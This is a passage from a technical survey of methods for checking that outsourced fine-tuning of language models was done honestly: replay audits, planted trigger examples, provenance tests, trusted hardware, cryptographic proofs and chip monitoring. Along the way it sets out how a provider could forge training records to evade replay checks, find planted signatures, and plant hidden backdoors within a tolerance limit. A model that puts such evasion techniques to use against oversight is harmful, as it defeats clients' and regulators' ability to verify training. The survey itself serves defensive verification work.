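Suppose x and y are both 1, a is 0.5, b starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. If the agreed base weight is 0.6, the slope is −0.2 and b becomes 0.02. If the provider secretly uses a base weight of 0.2, the slope is −0.4 and b becomes 0.04. A verifier who replays the step with the agreed base weight gets 0.02, not the recorded 0.04. With AdamW, the first update depends almost entirely on the sign of the slope, so b might match after one step, but the optimizer state would not.

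If the provider uses the wrong base from the start, every segment is false, so a single replay should be enough to detect it. If the provider changes the base after 1,000 of 3,000 steps, B and A continue without a jump, so looking for large weight changes would not help. But all the later segments are false, and three random replays would catch the switch about 97% of the time.

The client can also check the delivered model without a replay. If the provider has merged the small matrices into the full weights, the client can subtract the published W₀ from them. The result should equal (α/r) × B × A, which has rank at most r. For r = 8, all 4,096 rows should be combinations of the same eight rows, apart from rounding. If the provider used another base model, the result also contains the difference between the two bases, which will almost certainly have a much higher rank.

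If the client receives only B and A, it can attach them to the agreed base. In the one-weight example, training on the weaker base would eventually make b × a equal to 0.8. Adding that to the agreed weight of 0.6 gives an output of 1.4 instead of 1. Ordinary tests would probably reveal this mismatch if the two base models were unrelated, but not if they were closely related. For example, a provider might train on a quantised copy of the right base model, which stores each weight with fewer digits and needs less memory. The client might not notice the difference from ordinary tests, so it would need a replay to detect it.

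### What the substitution experiments leave out

None of VERITRAIN, SciCheck, AFTUNE and ReplayAudit includes a live experiment in which a provider secretly fine-tunes a different model. VERITRAIN assumes that everyone knows the network's structure, and its simulated cheats all use that structure.

Xia and colleagues list a cheaper base model as a threat but tested it only in simulated 200-step runs with ten checks. When the base model was swapped at five steps, the simulated verifier rejected 99.4 to 99.8% of runs because the fingerprint of the agreement did not match. The simulator itself decided which steps would fail. When Xia and colleagues left the agreement's fingerprint out of the records, the verifier did not detect base swaps.

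The lack of live tests matters little for unrelated models, because the wrong base model could not plausibly produce the right updates at every step. Detection is less certain for closely related models, since a replay with a loose tolerance might accept their small errors. Su and colleagues' gradient check easily detected 16-bit arithmetic in place of 32-bit, which gives some reason for optimism, but they did not test a quantised base model.

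### An extra task that the model learns last

Some methods need only the returned model, not a training record. In *Verifying the Quality of Outsourced Training on Clouds*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) add an extra task that the model can learn only after it has converged on the main one. The client measures the returned model's performance on the extra task and compares it with a threshold set by a statistical test.

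The method relies on the difference between normally labelled examples and randomly labelled ones. Normal examples share patterns, so learning one helps with the others. A model can only memorise random labels one by one. For a small step on all n examples, the loss on example i falls by about

η × (gᵢ·g₁ + gᵢ·g₂ + … + gᵢ·gₙ) / n

where gᵢ is the list of slopes for example i, and gᵢ·gⱼ is large when two examples pull the weights in the same direction. Suppose every list has length 1, there are 50,000 normal examples, and the product averages 0.01 between two different normal examples and 0 whenever a random label is involved. The sum is then about 501 for a normal example and 1 for a randomly labelled one, so the model initially learns normal examples about 500 times faster. As it masters them, their slopes shrink, and the random labels begin to have an effect.

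In the experiments, models that passed reached at least 96% of their best performance, and adding the extra task reduced accuracy by less than 0.25%. This is useful to a client whose contract requires training until convergence, but 96% is a loose limit for counting epochs, since the legal-text model described earlier reached 96.4% of its three-epoch score after one epoch. An honest provider might fail the test if the client ordered too few epochs for the model to converge. The test also does not identify the model, since a smaller network could converge and then memorise the extra examples too.

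### Planting examples in the fine-tuning data

Zhang, Pal and colleagues (2024), in *vTune*, use a few recognisable examples to check the fine-tuning of language models:

1. The client samples some of its own examples and uses a language model to generate two phrases, a trigger and a signature.
2. It adds the trigger to the end of each sampled question and the signature to the start of each answer, then shuffles the new examples into the data.
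3. After training, it gives the returned model ten of the planted questions and counts the answers that contain the exact signature.

For example, the planted questions might all end with "before the harbour lights fade" and the answers begin with "Copper lanterns, as agreed." A model that never trained on the data would be unlikely to produce the signature. Zhang, Pal and colleagues tested seven datasets and estimated that even a provider who knew how the client generated the signature would have less than a 10⁻³² chance of guessing it.

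They planted examples equal to about 0.5% of most datasets and required the signature in at least 10% of the answers to pass. After honest fine-tuning of the open language models Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, the signature appeared for at least 60% of the planted questions in 13 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Llama on Japanese news summaries, with 36%. At a 36% rate, an honest provider would fail a ten-question test about 1% of the time. The planted examples had little effect on the models' ordinary performance.

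The method also works when the client never sees the weights. Zhang, Pal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo for three epochs through OpenAI's service, using two datasets of 1,500 examples. The signature appeared for every planted question.

### What planted examples miss

A provider who stops early can pass the test, because one epoch was enough for both Gemma and Llama to learn the signature reliably on four of the seven datasets. Zhang, Pal and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot prove the provider used the requested model or ran the promised number of iterations. Jin and colleagues conclude that it catches only a provider who skips fine-tuning completely.

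A provider can probably also drop much of the data. Zhang, Pal and colleagues calculate that, with 50 planted examples in 10,000 and a pass mark of half, a provider would need about 51% of the data to have a 50% chance of passing. They assume the model gives the signature only for planted questions it trained on. But all the planted questions share a trigger, so a model that learned from a few would probably give it for the rest too. In a separate test with Gemma, five planted examples were enough and two were not. A random tenth of the data contains at least five of the 50 planted examples 57% of the time, and a random fifth does 98% of the time.

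A client might do better with ten different pairs of trigger and signature, each in only five examples. If a provider trained on a random half of the data, about half of the signatures would have two or fewer of their five examples included, and those signatures should be missing from the model. This prediction depends on the threshold found with Gemma, and Zhang, Pal and colleagues did not test such a design.

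The provider may also find the planted examples and train only on those. GPT-4o found them in one of 11 tests, where they made up 10% of a 100-example dataset, but much stronger models now exist. A simple search for repeated phrases is more worrying because, in two of five datasets, looking for the most frequent ten-word phrases reached the signature after only 0.5% of the examples, about as many as were planted. Zhang, Pal and colleagues consider this attack unreliable because the provider doesn't know the signature's length, but a provider could easily try several lengths.

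### Testing where the returned model came from

Planted examples show that a model was trained on the client's data, and newer tests check which base model it came from. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) relies on the fact that fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly. The tester gives the same prompts to the returned model, the claimed base model and several unrelated control models, and compares how often their outputs agree.

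Suppose the returned model agrees with the claimed base on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 450. This 17-percentage-point gap is far larger than chance would explain, so the claimed base is probably the parent. If both figures were about 450, the test would give no evidence for the provider's claim. If the controls leave out the likely substitute, the test could mistake a sibling of the agreed model for the model itself.

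*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) instead extracts a fingerprint from the base model, meaning a behavioural pattern rather than a hash, and checks whether the suspect model preserves it. The tester needs full access to the base model but only API access to the suspect. An untouched base model would pass either test perfectly, so a client also needs planted examples or other evidence of training.

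### Testing the model behind an API

A provider that hosts the finished model can train it honestly and then serve a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists four likely substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a quantised copy, a model from another family and a different fine-tuned version.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one API response per prompt. The client generates many responses to the same prompt with its own trusted copy of the model, scores them along with the API's response, and finds where the API's response ranks. If both models are the same, the ranks over many prompts should be spread evenly. Too many very high or very low ranks suggest a substitute. The paper tests the method on quantised, fine-tuned and completely replaced models.

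A provider can make substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual responses that remain unusual for the claimed model at every plausible temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. Honest providers run the same model in different ways, and a fair test has to accept them all. Competing tests that allowed for the same range of honest settings could not detect a 10% substitution with 200 requests. The experiments covered 26 honest endpoints, six substitute models and 143,955 responses. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and used two to eight minutes of GPU time.

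These tests need a copy of the correct model, or at least a way to score text with it. A client that has its fine-tuned weights can run them and check the hosted version against the results. With only API access to the fine-tuned model, the client has nothing to compare it with, though it can still test the provider's hosted base model if that model's weights are public.

### Comparing the record with the returned model

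Unlike a test of the returned model's behavior, a weight record shows how the provider made the model. The table lists the results expected from how each method works, assuming the verifier checks the starting and final fingerprints, verifies that the segments join up, and replays enough of them.

| What the provider did | Weight record and replay | Extra task | Planted examples | Test of origin |
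|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained a smaller network | Detects | Misses if it converges | Misses | Usually detects |
| Started from a weaker checkpoint | Detects | Misses if it converges | Misses | Detects unless closely related |
| Swapped in another model partway | Detects if the false segment is checked | Misses if it converges | Misses | Detects unless closely related |
| Returned the base model untouched | Detects | Detects | Detects | Misses |
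| Trained for one epoch instead of three | Detects | Detects only if training has not converged | Usually misses | Misses |

A client who receives the weights can start by comparing matrix sizes and fingerprints, which takes almost no computing. The client can then replay a few segments of the training run to check both the base model and the amount of training. If the client has only API access and no training record, planted examples and a test of origin can together give good evidence that the provider trained the agreed model on the client's data, but neither can show whether the training ran for one epoch or three.

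## Prototypes for large models: cost, secrecy and trust

A client needs the weights to replay training steps, but a company that fine-tunes its own secret model will not hand them over. Clients who fine-tune models such as GPT or Gemini, for example, can use the result only through an API. Jin and colleagues built AFTUNE for this case. It replays the steps on the provider's own machine, inside a trusted execution environment, and the client learns only whether the result matched. The main alternative is a cryptographic proof that the provider did the arithmetic correctly.

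### Cutting the run into blocks

A processor's protected memory is too small for training a large model. Jin and colleagues had 16 gigabytes, which the weights of Llama-3.1-8B alone fill in 16-bit arithmetic. AFTUNE therefore divides a run by layers as well as by steps. In the standard setting, each block covers four neighbouring layers over eight consecutive steps. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and training on 2,048 examples at a batch size of 16 takes 128 steps, so the run has 8 × 16 = 128 blocks.

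At every step, the provider saves the activations that each group of layers passes up to the next and the gradients that come back down. At the start and end of each block, it also saves the weights and the optimizer state. It sends the client fingerprints of all these records.

With the saved activations and gradients, a verifier no longer needs the rest of the network to check one weight's update. The earlier two-weight network has output w₂ × w₁ × x, and its loss is half the squared error. Suppose x and y are 1, w₁ is 0.5, w₂ is 1, and each weight is in its own block. The first block passes the activation 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the second, which outputs 0.5 and sends back the gradient (0.5 − 1) × 1 = −0.5. The slope for w₁ is this gradient times x, or −0.5. A verifier can therefore use the recorded gradient to check the update of w₁ without loading w₂.

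That replay does not show whether the recorded gradient was right, but a replay of the second block does. Each block starts from numbers that other blocks produced, and the chain leads back to the base model's fingerprint and the client's own inputs and labels. To check a block, the client and the protected program go through these steps:

1. After the provider has sent all its fingerprints, the client picks a block.
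2. The program loads the block's records and compares them with the fingerprints.
3. It runs the four layers forward and backward for eight steps and updates their weights.
4. It compares the results with the recorded values, allowing a small relative difference, and tells the client whether the block passed.

A client of a secret model can use the published fingerprint to confirm that its job started from the model the provider fingerprinted, but it has to trust that this is the model the provider advertises.

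### What AFTUNE costs

Jin and colleagues measured the costs while fine-tuning all the weights of two language models on 2,048 examples, using plain gradient descent.

| Model | Layers × steps per block | Extra training time | Storage | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 × 4 | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 8 | 21% | 146 GB | 48 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 16 | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |
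| Qwen3-14B | 2 × 4 | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 8 | 17% | 206 GB | 78 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 16 | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |

Computing fingerprints takes most of the extra time, because training stops while the GPU does it. To shorten the pause, AFTUNE splits each large array into chunks, hashes them in parallel, and then hashes the list of results. With AdamW, whose optimizer state is twice the size of the weights, the extra time for Llama in the 4 × 8 setting rose from 21% to 33%.

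These overheads are modest compared with training entirely inside the protected area, which took 211 seconds instead of 6.8 for ViT-Large, an image classifier small enough to fit there.

Storage is a bigger obstacle. LoRA shrinks the checkpoints but not the activations and gradients, so LoRA fine-tuning of Llama still took up about 118 gigabytes for 2,048 examples. At that rate, the example job of 300,000 example passes would need about 17 terabytes. ReplayAudit's LoRA checkpoints for a model of similar size, saved every five steps, would take up less than 40 gigabytes over the 3,000 steps. The extra storage lets the verifier check a few layers at a time.

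The checks take longer than the training they cover. Llama trained on the 2,048 examples in 63 seconds, while checking seven blocks one after another takes more than five minutes, plus up to 15 seconds of preparation for each block. This matters less for longer jobs, which need no more checks than short ones. The checks run on CPUs, so they don't occupy the provider's GPUs, and several can run at once if the provider has enough CPUs.

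### How likely AFTUNE is to catch skipped training

Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of the blocks in the Llama run gives a 99.3% chance of catching a provider who skips half the steps, and an 87.3% chance of catching one who skips a quarter. They derived these figures from the sampling formula and did not test them with a cheating provider. The calculation assumes that every block in a skipped stretch is false.

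A careful forger could probably use fewer false blocks. For a skipped stretch, the provider could record the same invented activations as the output of the first group of layers for every example, and a gradient of almost zero passing back from the last group. The six groups in between would then receive consistent numbers, and with plain gradient descent their weights would stay practically the same, so the provider could compute their part once and copy it for every skipped step. Replays of these middle blocks would match, and only the blocks in the first and last groups, two in eight, would be false.

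If the provider trained for one epoch instead of three, one block in six would then be false instead of the two in three originally assumed. The client would need 17 random checks instead of three for a 95% chance of catching it. Relying on two or three checks would not be safe, but 17 checks of Llama blocks take about 14 minutes of processor time, so the client can allow for such a forger.

Sabotage is harder to rule out. Jin and colleagues planted hidden behaviour in four of Llama's layers with two published attacks, and replaying the altered blocks revealed large deviations. They also searched for the smallest weight changes that would plant a chosen behaviour, which were orders of magnitude larger than the numerical noise. But AFTUNE limits the relative distance between replayed and recorded weights, and Su and colleagues defeated a distance limit on an image classifier when segments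 were only ten steps long. The two experiments used different tolerances, so neither shows how safe AFTUNE's limit is against a determined attacker.

AFTUNE can also check the answers of a hosted model. Recording the activations for a request slowed Llama by 4 to 14% and took up at most 4 megabytes, and checking one block took 6 to 13 seconds. In 16-bit arithmetic, however, the noise was about as large as the changes an attacker would need to alter an answer. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend at least 32-bit arithmetic, which doubles the memory the model needs.

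### Trusting the provider's processor

The protected hardware has to withstand attacks by the company that owns the machine. Jin and colleagues leave attacks on the hardware out of scope and concede that a successful one would undermine their guarantees. A provider that broke the protection could approve its own false blocks, possibly for every client. VERITRAIN also depends on protected hardware, while Training Witnesses depends on scrambled code.

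Even when the hardware is sound, a provider who sees checks start during training may learn how often the client checks and which blocks it tends to choose, and could concentrate its cheating elsewhere. Jin and colleagues therefore advise clients to wait until training ends before checking. This requires the provider to keep every record until then, which for a long job means storing many terabytes.

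### Proving that the arithmetic is right

With a cryptographic proof, the verifier relies on mathematics instead of trusting the hardware. The provider commits to some numbers and produces a short file that lets the verifier confirm that a stated calculation on those numbers gives a stated result. Producing the file takes far more computing than the calculation itself.

VeriDL, by Dong and colleagues, is an early example from 2021. It hides the client's training data from the verifier but shows the verifier the weights. Its main tool is a bilinear pairing, a function e that can check a multiplication on disguised numbers. If g is a public starting element, the disguise of a number a is gᵃ, and

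e(gᵃ, gᵇ) = e(g, g)^(a × b)

Suppose an example has the features 2 and 3, and the weights into one unit are 4 and 5. The unit's weighted sum should be 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23. The verifier knows the weights but sees only g² and g³ in place of the features. It computes e(g², g⁴) × e(g³, g⁵) and checks that the result equals e(g, g)²³. After confirming the first layer's sums, it can calculate the later layers itself.

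The disguise is weak for simple data, because anyone can compute g⁰ through g²⁵⁵ and look up each pixel of an image whose values run from 0 to 255.

The proof covers only the end of training. The provider submits the loss of the returned model and the loss after one further round of training, and the verifier confirms both and checks that they differ by less than the agreed amount. This suits a client who ordered training until convergence. The proof gives no evidence of how many epochs the provider ran, since a provider could reach the same plateau in the loss with less training or start from somebody else's converged model.

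Dong and colleagues tested fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 10 to 50 units. The proofs were at most 25 megabytes, and checking one was more than 1,000 times faster than repeating the training on encrypted data. The researchers acknowledge that generating a proof is slow and suggest a version that needs less computation because it checks only a sample.

Later systems prove whole training steps, including the backward pass. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists published timings for one of them, Kaizen (2024). For an image classifier with 10.1 million weights, Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove a single step, and the verifier takes 0.13 seconds to check it. At that speed, proving all 3,000 steps of the example job would take about a month. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, one step of an 8-billion-weight model would take about eight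 days.

Sampling could reduce this. A provider could commit to all its checkpoints, wait for a random draw, and prove only the chosen steps. Kaizen would need about seven hours to prove 29 steps for the small classifier, which would give a 95% chance of catching a provider who faked a tenth of the steps. The client would see neither the weights nor the data and would not have to trust a processor. For a model with billions of weights, though, even 29 proofs would take months.

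### A proof for LoRA fine-tuning

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) tries to make proofs practical by limiting them to LoRA. The frozen weights stay hidden behind a fingerprint, and the proof covers the updates to the small added matrices and AdamW's running averages. The provider proves each step separately and combines the proofs into one file. On a server with four GPUs, a step took 16.8 seconds to prove with matrices of inner dimension 8, and 31.2 seconds with dimension 16. The final file was about 4 megabytes, and a laptop checked it in less than 0.2 seconds. At these rates, proving the example job's 3,000 steps would take 14 to 26 hours.

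Cryptographic proofs work with whole numbers, so the training has to use rounded arithmetic and approximate some functions with lookup tables. These approximations raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2 to 3%, so the client gets a slightly worse model.

These proving times look too low for a large model. Liang and colleagues needed 41 to 59 seconds on one GPU to prove the main operations of a single forward pass through models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, for one text of 512 tokens. The LoRA system's standard batch has 64 texts of 2,048 tokens, 256 times as many, and its proof is supposed to include the backward pass as well. Using four GPUs instead of one can't explain such a large gap.

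The paper never names its base model, which may have been much smaller. Alternatively, the proof may leave out much of the frozen network's computation, since the paper's estimate of proof size counts only the trained matrices and the attention operations. In that case, a provider might feed invented activations into the trained matrices and still get a valid proof. Without a named model, the paper's results are poor evidence that proofs of fine-tuning are practical for models with billions of weights.

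### Proving the result instead of the training

Liang and colleagues prove a model's test score rather than its training. The provider commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the provider can't tune the model to them. The provider then returns the model's loss on those texts and a proof that the committed weights produce that loss.

The proof covers one forward pass, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on how long the training took. Committing to a model, which is done once per model, took 138 to 206 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, the proof for one text would take an estimated 131 seconds, and the auditor would need less than half a second to check it. Liang and colleagues got these times by adding up measurements of separate operations on made-up numbers, and have not yet timed a complete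 proof for a real model.

The proof lets the client trust the reported loss, but a good loss is only weak evidence that the provider ran every epoch. The proof is more useful against substitution. If the client also asks for the base model's loss, it can check whether fine-tuning made a difference on examples the provider had never seen.

### How the systems compare

The table compares these prototypes with those from earlier sections. The overhead figures come from different models and machines, so small differences between rows mean little.

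| System | What the verifier sees | What it must trust | Extra cost to the provider | Cost to the verifier | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERITRAIN | A verdict and the final model | Protected hardware, and statistical tests that a better forger may pass | Saving weights every epoch and about 4 minutes for the check | Full-length reference runs | About 80,000 trained weights |
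| SciCheck's spot-check | Data and states for ten segments | Its own tolerance | Storing states for each segment until the draw | 1.5 to 13% of the time for retraining | About 500,000 weights |
| ReplayAudit | Data and LoRA checkpoints for the sampled steps | Matching GPU and software | 13 to 50% more training time (7 billion weights) | About 2.5 minutes for ten checks | 14 billion weights (LoRA) |
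| OVIG | Data and states for the sampled segments | Whoever calibrates the limits | Mainly storage, 46.5 GiB for a million steps | 14.3% extra computing for five verifiers, plus calibration | 4 billion weights, about 25 million of them trained |
| Training Witnesses | A signed record and the final model | Scrambled code on the provider's machine | Up to 19% more time | Reading a short record | 2.02 billion weights |
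| Verde, by Arun and colleagues | Fingerprints and one disputed operation | That one of two providers is honest | 67 to 374% more time | Payment for a second full run | 8 billion weights (LoRA) |
| OPEN-1B, by Donaghy and colleagues | Everything | That auditors cover enough steps | Training 5 to 7 times slower, plus hashing | Repeating whole steps | 1.61 billion weights |
| AFTUNE, by Jin and colleagues | A verdict | Protected hardware | 11 to 36% more time and 131 to 304 GB per 2,048 examples | 21 to 122 seconds per block, on the provider's processor | 14 billion weights |
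| VeriDL, by Dong and colleagues | Weights and disguised data | Cryptography | Slow, but no published time | A proof of up to 25 MB | At most 1 million weights |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Fingerprints and a proof | Cryptography, and a proof that covers the whole step | 17 to 31 seconds per step | Less than 0.2 seconds | Not stated |
| zkLLMPoT, by Liang and colleagues | A loss and a proof | Cryptography | Minutes to commit, 41 to 131 seconds per text | Less than half a second | 13 billion weights (estimate) |

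A client who is allowed to see the weights does not need a system that hides them, and ReplayAudit or OVIG would give it stronger evidence about skipped work while using less storage than AFTUNE. But AFTUNE is the only system in the table that has checked actual training steps of a named language model with billions of weights while keeping the weights secret from the client.

### Checks outside the laboratory

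In the experiments so far, the researchers introduced the cheating themselves. OPEN-1B comes closest to a large run in ordinary conditions, but the company Gensyn trained this model for itself, so it had no client to cheat. The run took 80,957 steps and processed 400 billion tokens in 29.5 days on 48 H100 GPUs.

The checks helped the team before any outsider used them. Engineering problems split the run into seven stretches. After each interruption, the team restarted from the latest checkpoint and used the hashes of the repeated steps to confirm that the restarted run matched the earlier one. Hashing the state added about six seconds to every step, or a fifth of the running time on the full cluster.

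The slow arithmetic also limited the model's performance. OPEN-1B averaged 50.1 on ten standard benchmarks, while OLMo 2 1B, an open model trained on ten times as many tokens, averaged 61.5. Donaghy and colleagues attribute their shorter training partly to the overhead of making it reproducible.

They do not report how many steps outsiders have checked or how long a check takes, but their speed measurements allow an estimate of the time. A machine with eight H100 GPUs processed about 42,100 tokens per second, and most steps covered 4.72 million tokens. One H100 would therefore need about 15 minutes to repeat one step and more than two years to repeat them all. The published checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so an auditor checking a step halfway between two of them would first have to replay about 50 others, unless someone supplied the intermediate state. Volunteers could check a fair sample,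 but checking every step would take a large, well-organised group.

The auditors also depend on the company they are checking. Donaghy and colleagues call their exact-arithmetic library proprietary, and only that library reproduces the hashes. An auditor could repeat a step with ordinary software as a cross-check, but the results would match only approximately.

Decentralized training networks especially need such checks because they pool computers belonging to strangers. Arun and colleagues point out that a network could have a trusted party repeat every task, which costs too much, or admit only approved machines, which shuts out most potential suppliers. Verde is meant to avoid both problems. But Gensyn's documentation for its test network lists no official swarms (groups of machines that train together) as currently running, and the company's live use of Verde, described earlier, does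 not involve training.

Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes a plan to start Psyche, its training network, with approved participants and open it up later. Approving participants reduces the risk of cheating without any check of the weights. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes an open network for reinforcement learning, with a verification pipeline and live public training metrics. The network's protection depends on the pipeline, because the metrics alone would be weak evidence. SciCheck's forger showed how easily a provider can invent them.

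### When the checker is a government

A provider can save money by claiming training that never happened, but a regulator has to worry about developers hiding training that breaks a rule. Replay works only on runs that the developer has declared, and even within a declared run, the memorisation tests of Choi and colleagues missed undeclared data.

A proof like that of Liang and colleagues is well suited to a regulator checking a declared model. After the developer commits to the weights, the regulator could choose test questions on a dangerous subject and learn the model's score without seeing the weights. The regulator would still need to confirm that the deployed model is the one the developer committed to.

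*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, one of Choi's co-authors, proposes monitoring chips to find undeclared training runs. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory that an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep records of its training runs. Inspectors would collect snapshots from some chips and ask the developer to show which run produced them, using a form of Proof-of-Learning. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

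The sampling formula applies to chips as well as to steps. If a hidden run uses 1,000 of a country's 100,000 chips, inspecting 299 random chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that took part. This assumes that each chip in the run saved a snapshot that the owner could not delete or alter.

Rival states would find that last assumption hard to accept. AFTUNE's client relies on a processor company that has little to gain from helping a provider cheat, but a state that inspects a rival may have to rely on chips that the rival designed or that sit in the rival's data centres. Cryptographic proofs avoid this problem for declared runs, but they can't reveal an unreported cluster.
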